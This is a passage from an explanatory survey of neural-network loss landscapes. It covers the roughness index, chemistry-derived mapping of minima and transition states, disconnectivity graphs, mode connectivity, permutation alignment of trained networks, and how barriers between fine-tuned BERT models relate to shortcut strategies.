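| III | Low | Low | Crosses a barrier |
| IV | Low | Low | Stays nearly level |

Test accuracy was highest in the part of regime IV where separately trained networks also gave similar outputs. Yang and colleagues measured this similarity with a score called CKA.

Curvature alone often predicted test accuracy wrongly. Regime III had almost the same largest eigenvalues as the part of regime IV where trained networks were less similar to each other, but its test accuracy was lower. When 10% of the training labels were random, the networks were narrow and the learning rate was constant, some networks in the sharp regimes I and II had higher test accuracy than flatter ones in regime III. Yang and colleagues suggest that training in regime III had explored too little. More training data raised accuracy, but only CKA changed in the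 direction that would predict the gain. Curvature rose, and the networks became less well connected.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of a few networks, because Yang and colleagues varied the settings systematically. But CKA, the measure that tracked the benefit of more data, compares what networks output, so it doesn't measure the loss landscape.

Mode connectivity uses a curve that can bend through the full parameter space, so it isn't tied to a fixed slice. The result depends on how well the search works, because a better curve may exist even if the best one found crosses a barrier. *LossLens* (2024) proposes using merge trees and barcodes alongside mode connectivity and CKA, because the trees and barcodes also show how deep the minima are relative to one another.

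### The roughness index

Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, propose a simpler summary. They plot the loss along many random, filter-normalised lines through a solution. For each line $f$, running from $-l$ to $l$, they add up all the rises and falls and divide by the line's length and its range of losses:

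$$T(f)=\frac{1}{2l\,(\max f-\min f)}\int_{-l}^{l}|f'(s)|\,ds$$

The roughness index is the standard deviation of $T$ across the lines divided by its mean. If $l=1$ and the loss falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, then $T=1$. A bump of height 0.5 in the middle adds 1 to the total travel and raises $T$ to 1.5. If half the lines have the bump, the index is $0.25/1.25=0.2$.

However, the index is zero if every line has the same bump, because it measures how much roughness varies between directions. It is also zero for any quadratic surface, so it can't be used to distinguish a sharp minimum from a flat one, or a minimum from a saddle.

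Wu and colleagues applied the index to the two losses that Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard later compared, the squared error in a physics equation and the Deep Ritz energy. In a small ResNet, with lines reaching 0.001 either side of the solution, the index was 0.011 for the squared error and 0.731 for the energy. When the lines reached 0.05, the values were 0.042 and 0.088, so the gap depends heavily on how far the lines reach. In a fully connected network with much shorter lines, the two losses had nearly the same index.

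They argue that the squared-error method is more accurate because its landscape is smoother. But they compared the landscapes using networks of width 4, where the two methods were about equally accurate, with relative errors of 0.071% and 0.076%. The energy method was much more accurate at widths 2 and 3, and the squared-error method was much more accurate at widths 5 and 6.

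## What do methods from chemistry find in neural networks?

Chemists also work with surfaces that have too many dimensions to draw. A molecule's potential energy depends on the positions of all its atoms, so even a small molecule can have an energy landscape with dozens of dimensions. Chemists summarise these landscapes by listing their minima and the lowest passes between them. David Wales, a chemist at the University of Cambridge, and several groups of colleagues have applied these methods, and much of the same software, to neural networks.

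### Energy and loss

Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*, match the two kinds of landscape roughly as follows:

| Molecule | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the atoms | Parameters |
| Potential energy | Loss |
| Stable shape | Local minimum |
| Most stable shape | Lowest minimum |
| Transition state between two shapes | Lowest pass between two minima |
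| Temperature | A number the researcher chooses |

A transition state is a saddle point where the surface slopes downhill along exactly one line, in both directions. The Murrell–Laidler theorem, from chemistry, guarantees that the lowest route between two minima crosses only transition states, not other kinds of saddle. If the highest point of a route had two independent downhill directions, you could lower the route by shifting it sideways.

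The analogy is weakest for temperature. A molecule's temperature determines how often it gains enough energy to cross a pass. A loss function has no temperature, so Niroomand and colleagues call the temperature they use fictitious.

But the noise in training can play a similar role. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats this noise as an effective temperature, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data.) In chemistry, the time to cross a barrier of height $\Delta E$ at temperature $T$ grows as $e^{\Delta E/T}$. The logarithm of the escape time should therefore increase linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate.

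The researchers measured how long training took to escape from one poor solution at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, and a straight line fitted the results closely ($R^2=0.991$). The batch size stayed at 64, so this experiment tests only the formula's dependence on learning rate. The escape times implied a barrier far higher than the climb of 0.003 along the lowest path, so that climb alone would not have predicted them.

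Another difference is that a molecule spends most of its time near a minimum, whereas a network only has to work well enough to be useful. Böttcher and Wheeler's trained ResNet-56 had a very low training loss at a point where the loss still had downhill directions. A complete list of minima could therefore leave out the networks people use. The lowest minimum is the shape a molecule settles into at low temperature, but for a network it is only the best fit to the training data, and it may do worse on new data than a minimum with a higher loss.

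### Finding the minima and passes

Chitturi, Verpoort and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective: new insights from loss function landscapes of neural networks*, describe the procedure:

1. **Collect minima by basin-hopping.** Start from any parameters and go downhill to a minimum. Change the parameters at random and go downhill again. If the new minimum is lower, continue from there. If it is higher by $\Delta$, continue from there with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and otherwise go back. At a temperature of 0.1, this accepts a rise of 0.05 about 61% of the time and a rise of 0.3 about 5% of the time. Save every distinct minimum.
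2. **Stretch an elastic band between two minima.** The band is a chain of intermediate networks joined by imaginary springs. An optimiser lowers the chain while the springs keep its members spread out. The high points that remain are candidates for passes.
3. **Refine each candidate.** Climb along one eigenvector of the Hessian and descend in all the other directions until the gradient is zero. The result is a transition state if the Hessian there has exactly one negative eigenvalue.
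4. **Find out what it connects.** Take a small step to either side along the downhill direction, then go downhill to a minimum each time.
5. **Repeat** for other pairs until there is enough to draw the landscape.

These searches need smooth second derivatives, so the networks use tanh instead of ReLU. They also need a landscape without perfectly flat directions, but a classifier's landscape has them by default. The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its outputs, so adding the same number to the bias of every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. To remove such directions, the researchers add a penalty to the loss, equal to a small coefficient times the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty also changes the landscape they are mapping, because a larger coefficient leaves fewer minima.

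### A disconnectivity graph

Suppose the search finds minima A, B and C with losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30. One pass, at 0.20, joins A to B, and another, at 0.50, joins B to C. The next step is to ask which minima can reach one another without going above a given loss:

| Loss limit | Groups of connected minima |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | A alone, B alone |
| 0.25 | A with B |
| 0.35 | A with B, C alone |
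| 0.45 | A with B, C alone |
| 0.55 | A with B and C |

A disconnectivity graph draws this table as a tree. The vertical axis is the loss, horizontal position has no meaning, and a line rises from each minimum. The lines from A and B start at 0.10 and 0.12 and join at 0.20, and C's line starts at 0.30 and joins them at 0.50. (Software usually checks evenly spaced limits, as in the table, so it would draw these joins at 0.25 and 0.55.) Going from B to A requires a climb of 0.08, and going from A to C requires a climb of 0.40. A third pass at 0.60 between A and C would leave the tree unchanged, because a lower route already connects them.

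A disconnectivity graph is the same kind of tree as the merge trees described earlier. A merge tree needs the loss at every point of a grid, which restricts it to a slice. A disconnectivity graph uses minima and passes found in the full parameter space, so it has no false minima created by slicing. However, the search may miss some minima or passes. The graph doesn't show that a minimum is missing, and a missing pass can make a barrier look higher than it is.

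Chemists look at the overall shape of the tree. If it has one main stem with short side branches, the landscape is a single funnel, and a search can usually reach the bottom easily. Several long stems mean several funnels, and a search can get stuck in the wrong one.

### Maps of small networks

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective: Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning*, trained networks to predict whether a cluster of three atoms would settle into an equilateral triangle or one of three straight lines, each with a different atom in the middle. Each network had one hidden layer and took the three starting distances between the atoms as inputs.

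| Hidden units | Parameters | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

Increasing the number of parameters from 28 to 52 multiplied the number of minima by more than 100. Similarly, the number of minima for a molecule grows exponentially as atoms are added. The number of passes found per minimum fell from about nine to fewer than two, perhaps because the search missed a larger share of the passes in the bigger networks.

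To see whether it matters which minimum training reaches, Ballard and colleagues compared each one with the lowest. They measured the fraction of examples that exactly one of the two got wrong. This fraction was small for all the low-lying minima, which means they classified much as the lowest one did, and it rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 for minima with higher losses. They describe the data as test data in the paper's text but as training data in a figure caption, so the comparison is uncertain evidence about new examples. In a related test with clearer results, which used only two of the distances as inputs, no other minimum did significantly better on test data than the one with the lowest training loss.

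Ballard and colleagues also fitted a wavy curve with five parameters to 100 noisy points and found 89 minima. The best had a loss about ten times lower than any other, and the other 88 didn't fit the data accurately. A landscape with very few dimensions can therefore be worse for training than one with many more.

Their largest example was a network with about 8,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Its graph was a single funnel, with all the minima in a narrow range of losses. On average, the shortest route between two of its 142 minima crossed about three passes, compared with six for the wavy curve. The networks at these minima misclassified between 13.3% and 16.2% of the test images. They fell into groups that made different mistakes, so networks with similar losses and error rates hadn't necessarily learned the same thing.

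The networks used to draw the graph were weak classifiers, trained on only 1,000 images with a strong penalty on large weights. A later critique noted that even a simple linear classifier has an error rate of about 12%. The penalty may account for some of the funnel's simplicity.

### Deeper networks and random labels

Adding layers creates many more minima, even if the number of parameters hardly changes. Chitturi and colleagues counted them for the three-atom task, using two distances as inputs and 1,000 training examples:

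| Hidden layers | Parameters | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 122 | 592 |
| 2 | 69 | 3,630 | 3,197 |
| 3 | 72 | 13,298 | 20,777 |

With only 100 training examples, the paper reports 65,591 minima for two layers and 193,036 for three, and describes both lists as far from complete. The two-layer list in the table must also be incomplete, because linking its 3,630 minima requires at least 3,629 passes.

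Chitturi and colleagues' counts of points with zero gradient conflict with a theoretical prediction. In *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018) used a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet, to represent a neural network. In their model, the number of these points falls as the network gets deeper. Chitturi and colleagues counted the points directly, but only for one small task.

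Having more minima does not necessarily make training harder. In *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020) found that the landscape is a funnel if the network is shallow or has plenty of data. Deep networks with little data have many more minima, but these have similar losses and low barriers between them, so it hardly matters which one a training run reaches. The paper argues that this explains why simple training methods reach low losses. The landscape of a glass is different, because its atoms get trapped in disorder behind barriers of many different heights.

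A single funnel in the landscape can help explain why training reaches a low loss, but it doesn't show that the network will perform well on new data. Chitturi and colleagues mislabelled varying proportions of the training examples for their 74-parameter network and mapped the landscape again each time. The number of minima rose from 122 with correct labels to 266 with 10% of them wrong and 490 with all of them wrong, but the landscape always had a single funnel. The network trained on entirely wrong labels did worse than chance on correctly labelled test data. They conclude that the funnel probably comes from the network's design and not from the data.

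They then removed connections from the network, so that each hidden unit was linked only to nearby inputs and outputs. Keeping two or three neighbours produced many more minima than the full network, and the version with two did better on test data. When they also used a smaller network and cut the penalty on large weights to a tenth, separate funnels began to appear. The fully connected version still had a single funnel, so the penalty can't fully explain the shape of its landscape.

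### Heat capacity and frustration

Chemists can use a list of minima to predict how a substance changes with temperature. They first work out how likely the system is to be in each basin. For minimum $\alpha$, with loss $L_\alpha$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_\alpha(T) \propto \frac{e^{-L_\alpha/T}}{\sqrt{\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_\kappa}}$$

where the $\mu$s are the Hessian's eigenvalues at that minimum. A low loss makes a basin more likely, and so does a wide basin, which has small eigenvalues. The formula assumes that every basin is shaped like a parabola.

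If we ignore C in the example above, and B's width makes the factor $1/\sqrt{\mu_1\cdots\mu_\kappa}$ ten times as large for minimum B as for minimum A, the probability of B is 6% at a temperature of 0.004, because A's lower loss matters more than B's width. At 0.02, the width matters more and the probability of B rises to 79%. The heat capacity, which is the rate at which the average energy (here, the average loss) rises with temperature, peaks where the probability is shifting from A to B. In a real substance, a peak like this can mark melting or a change from one solid form to another.

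For a network, the peaks indicate groups of minima that differ in character. Ballard and colleagues found three peaks for the network with three hidden units, at temperatures of about 0.2, 9 and 20. The first came from competition between the two lowest minima. The largest depended on one minimum with a very small eigenvalue, where the parabola assumption breaks down. The exact height of a peak means little, but the peaks can help researchers choose which solutions to combine in an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions are pooled. Niroomand and colleagues report that combining different minima chosen this way works significantly better than combining minima at random.

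The frustration index measures how far high barriers separate the other minima from the lowest one. It is

$$f(T)=\sum_\alpha \tilde{p}_\alpha(T)\,\frac{L^\dagger_\alpha-L_0}{L_\alpha-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the lowest minimum, and $L^\dagger_\alpha$ is the highest loss on the best route from minimum $\alpha$ to the lowest minimum. The sum leaves out the lowest minimum, and $\tilde{p}_\alpha$ is the probability of minimum $\alpha$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the remaining minima add up to 1.

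In the three-minimum example, the fraction is $0.10/0.02=5$ for B and $0.40/0.20=2$ for C. If B has 80% of the remaining probability and C has 20%, the index is 4.4. B contributes most of this because it is nearly as good as A but hard to leave. Lowering the pass between A and B from 0.20 to 0.13 would reduce the index to 1.6.

Niroomand and colleagues expect a high index to make the lowest minimum harder to find and training less reproducible, because different random starts will lead to different minima. They add that this may not matter if the other minima are also good, and that it could even help by supplying varied networks for an ensemble. Their review does not test these suggested uses of the index.

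### Paths between large networks

Niroomand and colleagues put the limit for this kind of mapping at about 10,000 parameters, though complete maps are feasible only for much smaller networks. Chitturi and colleagues could search almost exhaustively for the low minima of the 74-parameter network, but only sampled those of a digit network with 7,960 parameters. For larger networks, researchers look for low-loss paths between a few trained networks instead of trying to list every minimum.

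Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, did this with an elastic-band method for image classifiers, one of which had about a million parameters. Ordinary springs cause two problems. If they are weak, the intermediate networks slide down away from the pass. If they are stiff, they pull the path straight and it cuts across the bends. The *nudged* elastic band avoids both by letting the loss push each network only at right angles to the path, while the springs pull only along it. If $\hat\tau$ is a direction of length 1 along the path, the force from the loss is

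$$F=-\left(\nabla L-(\nabla L\cdot\hat\tau)\,\hat\tau\right)$$

The term in brackets is the gradient minus its component along the path. Draxler and colleagues then replaced the springs by spacing the networks out again at each step.

The method works on the earlier toy landscape, where the loss is $(uv-1)^2$. The straight line from $(2,0.5)$ to $(0.5,2)$ has a loss of 0.32 at its midpoint, $(1.25,1.25)$. The gradient there is at right angles to the line, so the midpoint slides down to $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. The path now has two straight pieces, and the highest loss on either is about 0.016. Adding more points would lower this maximum further. The automated version adds a point wherever the loss between two neighbouring points rises well above the value expected from them.

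Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each design from different random starts. For the ResNets and DenseNets, no two networks shared more than 70% of their mistakes on test images. They first joined one network to the other nine, then replaced the worst paths with better ones. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.02 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.05, then A and C are joined by a path that peaks at no more than 0.05. Not every pair therefore needs its own search. Some average results are below. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

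| Network and images | Training loss of the networks | Highest training loss on the path | Test error of the networks | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 filters, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 1.089 | 1.155 | 39.6% | 40.6% |
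| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

The barriers are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, and the test error hardly changes along the paths. The barriers are less negligible compared with the trained networks' own losses. The loss of the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 rises sevenfold along the path, to a level the network first reached about halfway through training. These figures are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path.

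Draxler and colleagues conclude that the barriers between minima vanish as networks get wider and deeper. This mostly holds for simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the rise in loss from the minima to the highest point on the path between them was 0.095 with 12 filters and 0.058 with 96. But for ResNets on CIFAR-100, the rise grew from 0.065 with 8 layers to 0.255 with 56, because the loss at the minima fell more than the loss at the highest point.

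Working independently, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend is often enough. They keep the two trained networks $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed and train a third set of weights, $\theta$, which shapes the curve between them:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2$$

At each step, they choose a random $t$ between 0 and 1, compute the network's loss at $\phi(t)$, and adjust $\theta$ to reduce it. In the toy landscape, setting $\theta=(0.75,0.75)$ keeps the loss below 0.0003 all the way from $(2,0.5)$ to $(0.5,2)$.

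For VGG-16, a 16-layer network without skip connections, the error on CIFAR-10 test images reached 90%, no better than guessing, on the straight line between two trained networks. On the curve between them, it never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as at the ends. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the error reached 98.8% on the straight line and 26.1% on the curve, compared with about 24.4% at the ends.

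Scale symmetry could produce such a path without changing the network's predictions. To test for this, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the ResNet's path with those of a network further along. By 40% of the way, the averaged predictions had as few errors as an ensemble of the two separately trained networks. The path therefore passes through networks whose predictions differ enough to make averaging them useful.

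The low-loss path between two trained networks isn't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) later found low-loss regions with several dimensions that connect many independently trained networks.

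### Thousands of minima or one valley?

These results seem to contradict the maps of small networks, which show thousands of separate minima, partly because the two methods measure different things. A disconnectivity graph counts every minimum, however shallow, while a path search measures only how far the loss has to rise between two points. A landscape can have 10,000 minima and still be one connected region at a slightly higher loss, much as Verpoort and colleagues describe for deep networks. Draxler and Garipov and their colleagues also started from the points where SGD stopped, without checking that they were exact minima, so the valleys they found could contain any number of small dips.

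Network size also affects the barriers. Draxler and colleagues report that earlier work by Ballard's group found high barriers in a network with three hidden units, and that the barriers disappeared when the group added more units. Similarly, when Garipov and colleagues enlarged the fully connected layers of one image classifier, the worst loss on the curve moved closer to the losses at its ends.

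Draxler and colleagues explain this by spare capacity. The earlier two-unit network, which computes the absolute value of $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, is a simple example. If the units swap roles, each incoming weight has to pass through zero, and the network loses half of its function along the way. With a third, unused unit, the swap costs nothing:

1. While the third unit's outgoing weight is zero, set its incoming weight to −1. The output doesn't change.
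2. Gradually move the outgoing weight from the second unit to the third. Both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so their sum stays the same.
3. The second unit is now unused. Change its incoming weight from −1 to 1, then move the first unit's outgoing weight over to it.
4. The first unit is now unused. Change its incoming weight from 1 to −1, then move the third unit's outgoing weight over to it.

The first two units have now exchanged roles, the third is unused again, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. The larger network therefore has a zero-loss path between two solutions that are separated by a barrier in the smaller one. This proves that spare units can remove a barrier between two rearranged copies of the same solution. Separately trained networks usually differ in more than the order of their units, so for them the evidence comes from the paths found between them.

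## Do different minima solve a task in different ways?

When a molecule's landscape has several funnels, chemists look for structural features that the minima in one funnel share. Niroomand and Wales (2023), in *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, apply this idea to neural networks by looking for weights that hardly change across a group of neighbouring minima. They argue that these weights show which inputs the model relies on.

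### Weights that stay the same

The method starts from a disconnectivity graph:

1. Take the groups of connected minima at each loss level of the graph.
2. Remove minima that are symmetric copies of one another.
3. Compute each weight's standard deviation across the minima in a group.
4. If it is below 0.01, count the weight as conserved.

Step 2 is there because equivalent networks can have different weights. You can reorder the $n$ units of a hidden layer, or flip the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. That gives at least $n!\times 2^n$ versions of the same network, or 48 for three hidden units. A weight that was 0.8 in half the versions and −0.8 in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.8, although all the versions behave identically.

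Niroomand and Wales keep one minimum from each set of copies, but this doesn't put the units of different minima in the same order, and they don't describe a step that does. An important weight could still look variable because it feeds the first hidden unit at one minimum and the second at another.

The threshold is the same for weights of every size. A weight near 10 that varies by 1% has a standard deviation of 0.1 and fails the test, while a weight that always stays within 0.005 of zero passes. If training penalises large weights, it can push a useless weight close to zero at every minimum, so a weight may be conserved because the model doesn't use it. Finding out whether a conserved weight matters requires changing it and measuring the effect on the model.

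Niroomand and Wales did this for networks that detect credit-card fraud from 29 inputs. They scored each network by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random fraudulent payment as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the funnel with the lowest minimum, three weights were conserved, all attached to input number 6. Randomly permuting them cut the best AUC from about 0.95 to 0.76, while changing three random weights by the same magnitude left it at about 0.90 on average.

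This is good evidence that the network depends on those three weights, but weaker evidence for the method, because the control was too easy to beat. The conserved weights all belonged to one input, so changing them disrupted the network's use of that input, whereas changing three random weights usually spread the disruption over several inputs. A fairer control would change three weights attached to a different single input.

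The paper also reports no comparison with simpler methods. One is to choose the largest weights, which Niroomand and Wales call a reasonable sign of importance. Another is a standard attribution method, which estimates how much each input matters from how the output responds to small changes in that input. Either might have picked out input 6 from a single trained network, without mapping a landscape.

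Nobody can check whether it is sensible to rely on input 6, because the fraud data are anonymised and each input is a mixture of the original features. The paper's other task, an artificial checkerboard, has two inputs that both matter, so it can't test whether the method separates useful inputs from useless ones. All the networks had one hidden layer with only a few units.

A weight can also matter without being conserved. In the earlier toy model with output $ux_1+vx_2$ and loss $(u+v-1)^2$, the minima form the line $u+v=1$. Neither weight is conserved along this line, although every model on it needs at least one of its inputs.

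In the fraud networks, a second group of minima conserved weights attached to several different inputs. This could mean that the two groups detect fraud from different information, but the paper reports the disturbance test only for the group around the lowest minimum. Niroomand's doctoral thesis, *On Machine Learning Loss Landscapes* (2023), uses conserved weights to measure how relevant each input is.

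### Minima that specialise

*On the capacity and superposition of minima in neural network loss function landscapes* (2022) gives more direct evidence that small networks can divide up a task. When networks had too few parameters to fit all the relevant information, different minima specialised in different aspects of the problem, and a second network that combined their predictions classified better.

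If the model at one minimum detects stolen card numbers and the model at another detects fake shops, the combining network can learn which one to use for each payment. Niroomand and colleagues point out that the members of such an ensemble share an architecture, so they differ only in their parameters.

An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different mistakes, so the gain shows that networks at different minima behave differently, but not how each one reaches its answers. The explanation also depends on the network having too little capacity to fit everything at a single minimum, and a much larger network may have enough. For large networks, researchers compare trained networks in pairs.

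### Straight lines between networks

Curved low-loss paths join most of the trained image classifiers that researchers have tried to connect, so they are of little use for sorting networks into groups. A straight line is a stricter test. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier between two networks as

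$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a steady change from one end to the other. If the networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, a steady change would give 0.2 halfway, so if the loss peaks there at 0.5, the barrier is $0.5-0.2=0.3$. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers say the networks have linear mode connectivity.

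According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this usually requires the networks to share their early training or to have their hidden units lined up. In experiments on the first case, researchers copy a partly trained network and finish training the copies with different random batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that copies made early may end up in different basins, while later copies tend to stay connected.

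Networks with different random starts usually have large barriers between them. Entezari and colleagues measured these for four designs. Their barriers are in training error, where 1 would mean getting every image wrong:

| Network | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
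| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The tasks in all but the last column have ten classes, so a barrier of 0.90 means that the network halfway along the line does no better than guessing. Harder tasks and deeper networks had higher barriers. In the shallow networks, widening the layers first raised the barrier and then lowered it.

### Lining up the hidden units

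Some of these barriers exist only because the networks order their hidden units differently, as can happen with the earlier two-unit network that computes the absolute value of its input. Suppose network A has incoming weights 1 and −1, and network B, trained separately, has −0.9 and 1.1. Halfway between them, both weights are 0.05 and the output is close to zero. If you first swap B's units, the halfway weights are 1.05 and −0.95, and most of the barrier disappears.

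Entezari and colleagues conjecture more generally that, for wide enough networks, one can reorder the units of most solutions found by SGD so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They couldn't check every order, so they tested this indirectly by shuffling the units of a single trained network to make many copies, which have no barriers between them once the units are back in order. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between such copies resembled those between separately trained networks. The conjecture predicts this, but the result is weak support for it in deep networks. Barriers between deep networks are already so high that the network halfway between two solutions performs no better than chance, so two quite different sets of networks could show similar barriers.

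Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked for the right order directly. A ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ possible orders, and they prove that finding the one that best matches two networks' weights is NP-hard when there are more than two layers of weights. Their fastest method settles for a good match:

1. Choose one hidden layer at random and keep the order of all the others fixed.
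2. Reorder that layer's units in network B so that the weights into and out of it are as close as possible to network A's. With the other layers fixed, this is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve exactly.
3. Do the same for the other layers, and repeat until nothing changes.

This takes seconds and needs no data. A second method matches units that respond similarly to the same training examples and works about as well. Alignment completely removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. It lowered the barrier by 67% on ImageNet.

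Ainsworth and colleagues argue that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin once you account for reordering. If so, wide networks trained separately would differ mainly in the order of their units. Several results limit this claim:

- **Width.** Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that the CIFAR-10 result needed networks 16 to 32 times as wide as the standard ResNet-20. At the standard width and at twice that width, they still found large barriers after alignment.
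- **More than two networks.** *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence covers only pairs. One order of B's units may connect it to A while a different order connects it to C. With three networks, the barriers did shrink as width increased.
- **Training method.** Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD doesn't seem to find these, so the single basin describes where training ends up, not the landscape as a whole.

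Aligned networks aren't interchangeable either. Kiss and colleagues moved one aligned ResNet-20 a tenth of the way towards another, and its test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it the same distance towards a random point gave no gain. The other network's weights therefore held something useful that the first network lacked.

Attention heads in transformers have further symmetries, so reordering alone was not enough for these models. Theus and colleagues (2025) used these symmetries as well in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and found the first low-barrier and zero-barrier lines between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight-line connectivity in models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, once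 the subnetworks are matched as well as the units.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

The remaining barriers could be informative if they separated networks that solve the task differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on BERT, a pretrained language model. They compared 100 copies that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random initial weights of the final layer.

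These models can do well by taking a shortcut. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. Juneja and colleagues used HANS, a collection of such trick sentences, to test which models took this shortcut. They took the five best and five worst models on HANS and plotted the ordinary test loss along the lines between them. The loss stayed low between models in the same group, but there were barriers between the two groups.

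They compared all 100 models using the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the whole line has no barrier because the loss never rises above its ends. But the stretch from the second point to the fourth has a barrier of 0.2, which is the convexity gap. They estimated the gap from 11 points on each line, using 512 test sentence pairs.

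A clustering program given only these gaps found two clusters, with 12 models in the smaller one. Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, for which the trick examples rearrange the words:

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Inference, trick examples (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
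| Same question, ordinary examples (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Same question, trick examples (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses duplicates or reports false ones.

On the inference task, the clusters are almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences but behave very differently on the trick ones. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster rely more on grammar, but this leads them to a different shortcut, treating any grammatical part of the first sentence as following from it. Even the larger cluster got only 30% of the word-overlap examples right, while random guessing would get 50%.

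A model's cluster predicted its strategy much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. The clusters also persisted during training. In the question task, models near the centre of the smaller cluster moved further in, while those near its edge sometimes drifted into the larger cluster.

The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. In the question task, the clusters differed by only 0.012 on the trick examples, and the ordinary test separated them more cleanly. In a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, one model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, so sizeable barriers don't always separate models by strategy.

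Juneja and colleagues also found that the plain distance between two models' weights predicted strategy very well. They suggest that a basin may force models apart, and that this distance may then matter more than the barrier. They didn't test whether changing the barriers changed behaviour, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two matters.

They checked whether aligning the models' units would remove the barriers. Within each attention head, the units matched best in their original order, which makes sense for models that started from the same pretrained model. Later work on transformers used a wider set of symmetries, so this check isn't conclusive.

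### Image classifiers with a planted cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, had more control because they chose what their models would rely on. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images so that its position indicated the class. Networks learn this cue more easily than the appearance of aeroplanes or cats, so a model trained with the box relies on it, while one trained without it uses the picture.

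One way to define a model's mechanism is by which changes to its input it ignores. A model is invariant to a change, such as moving a box in an image, if that change doesn't raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. This definition is testable, but it covers which input features matter to a network, not the steps the network takes to use them.

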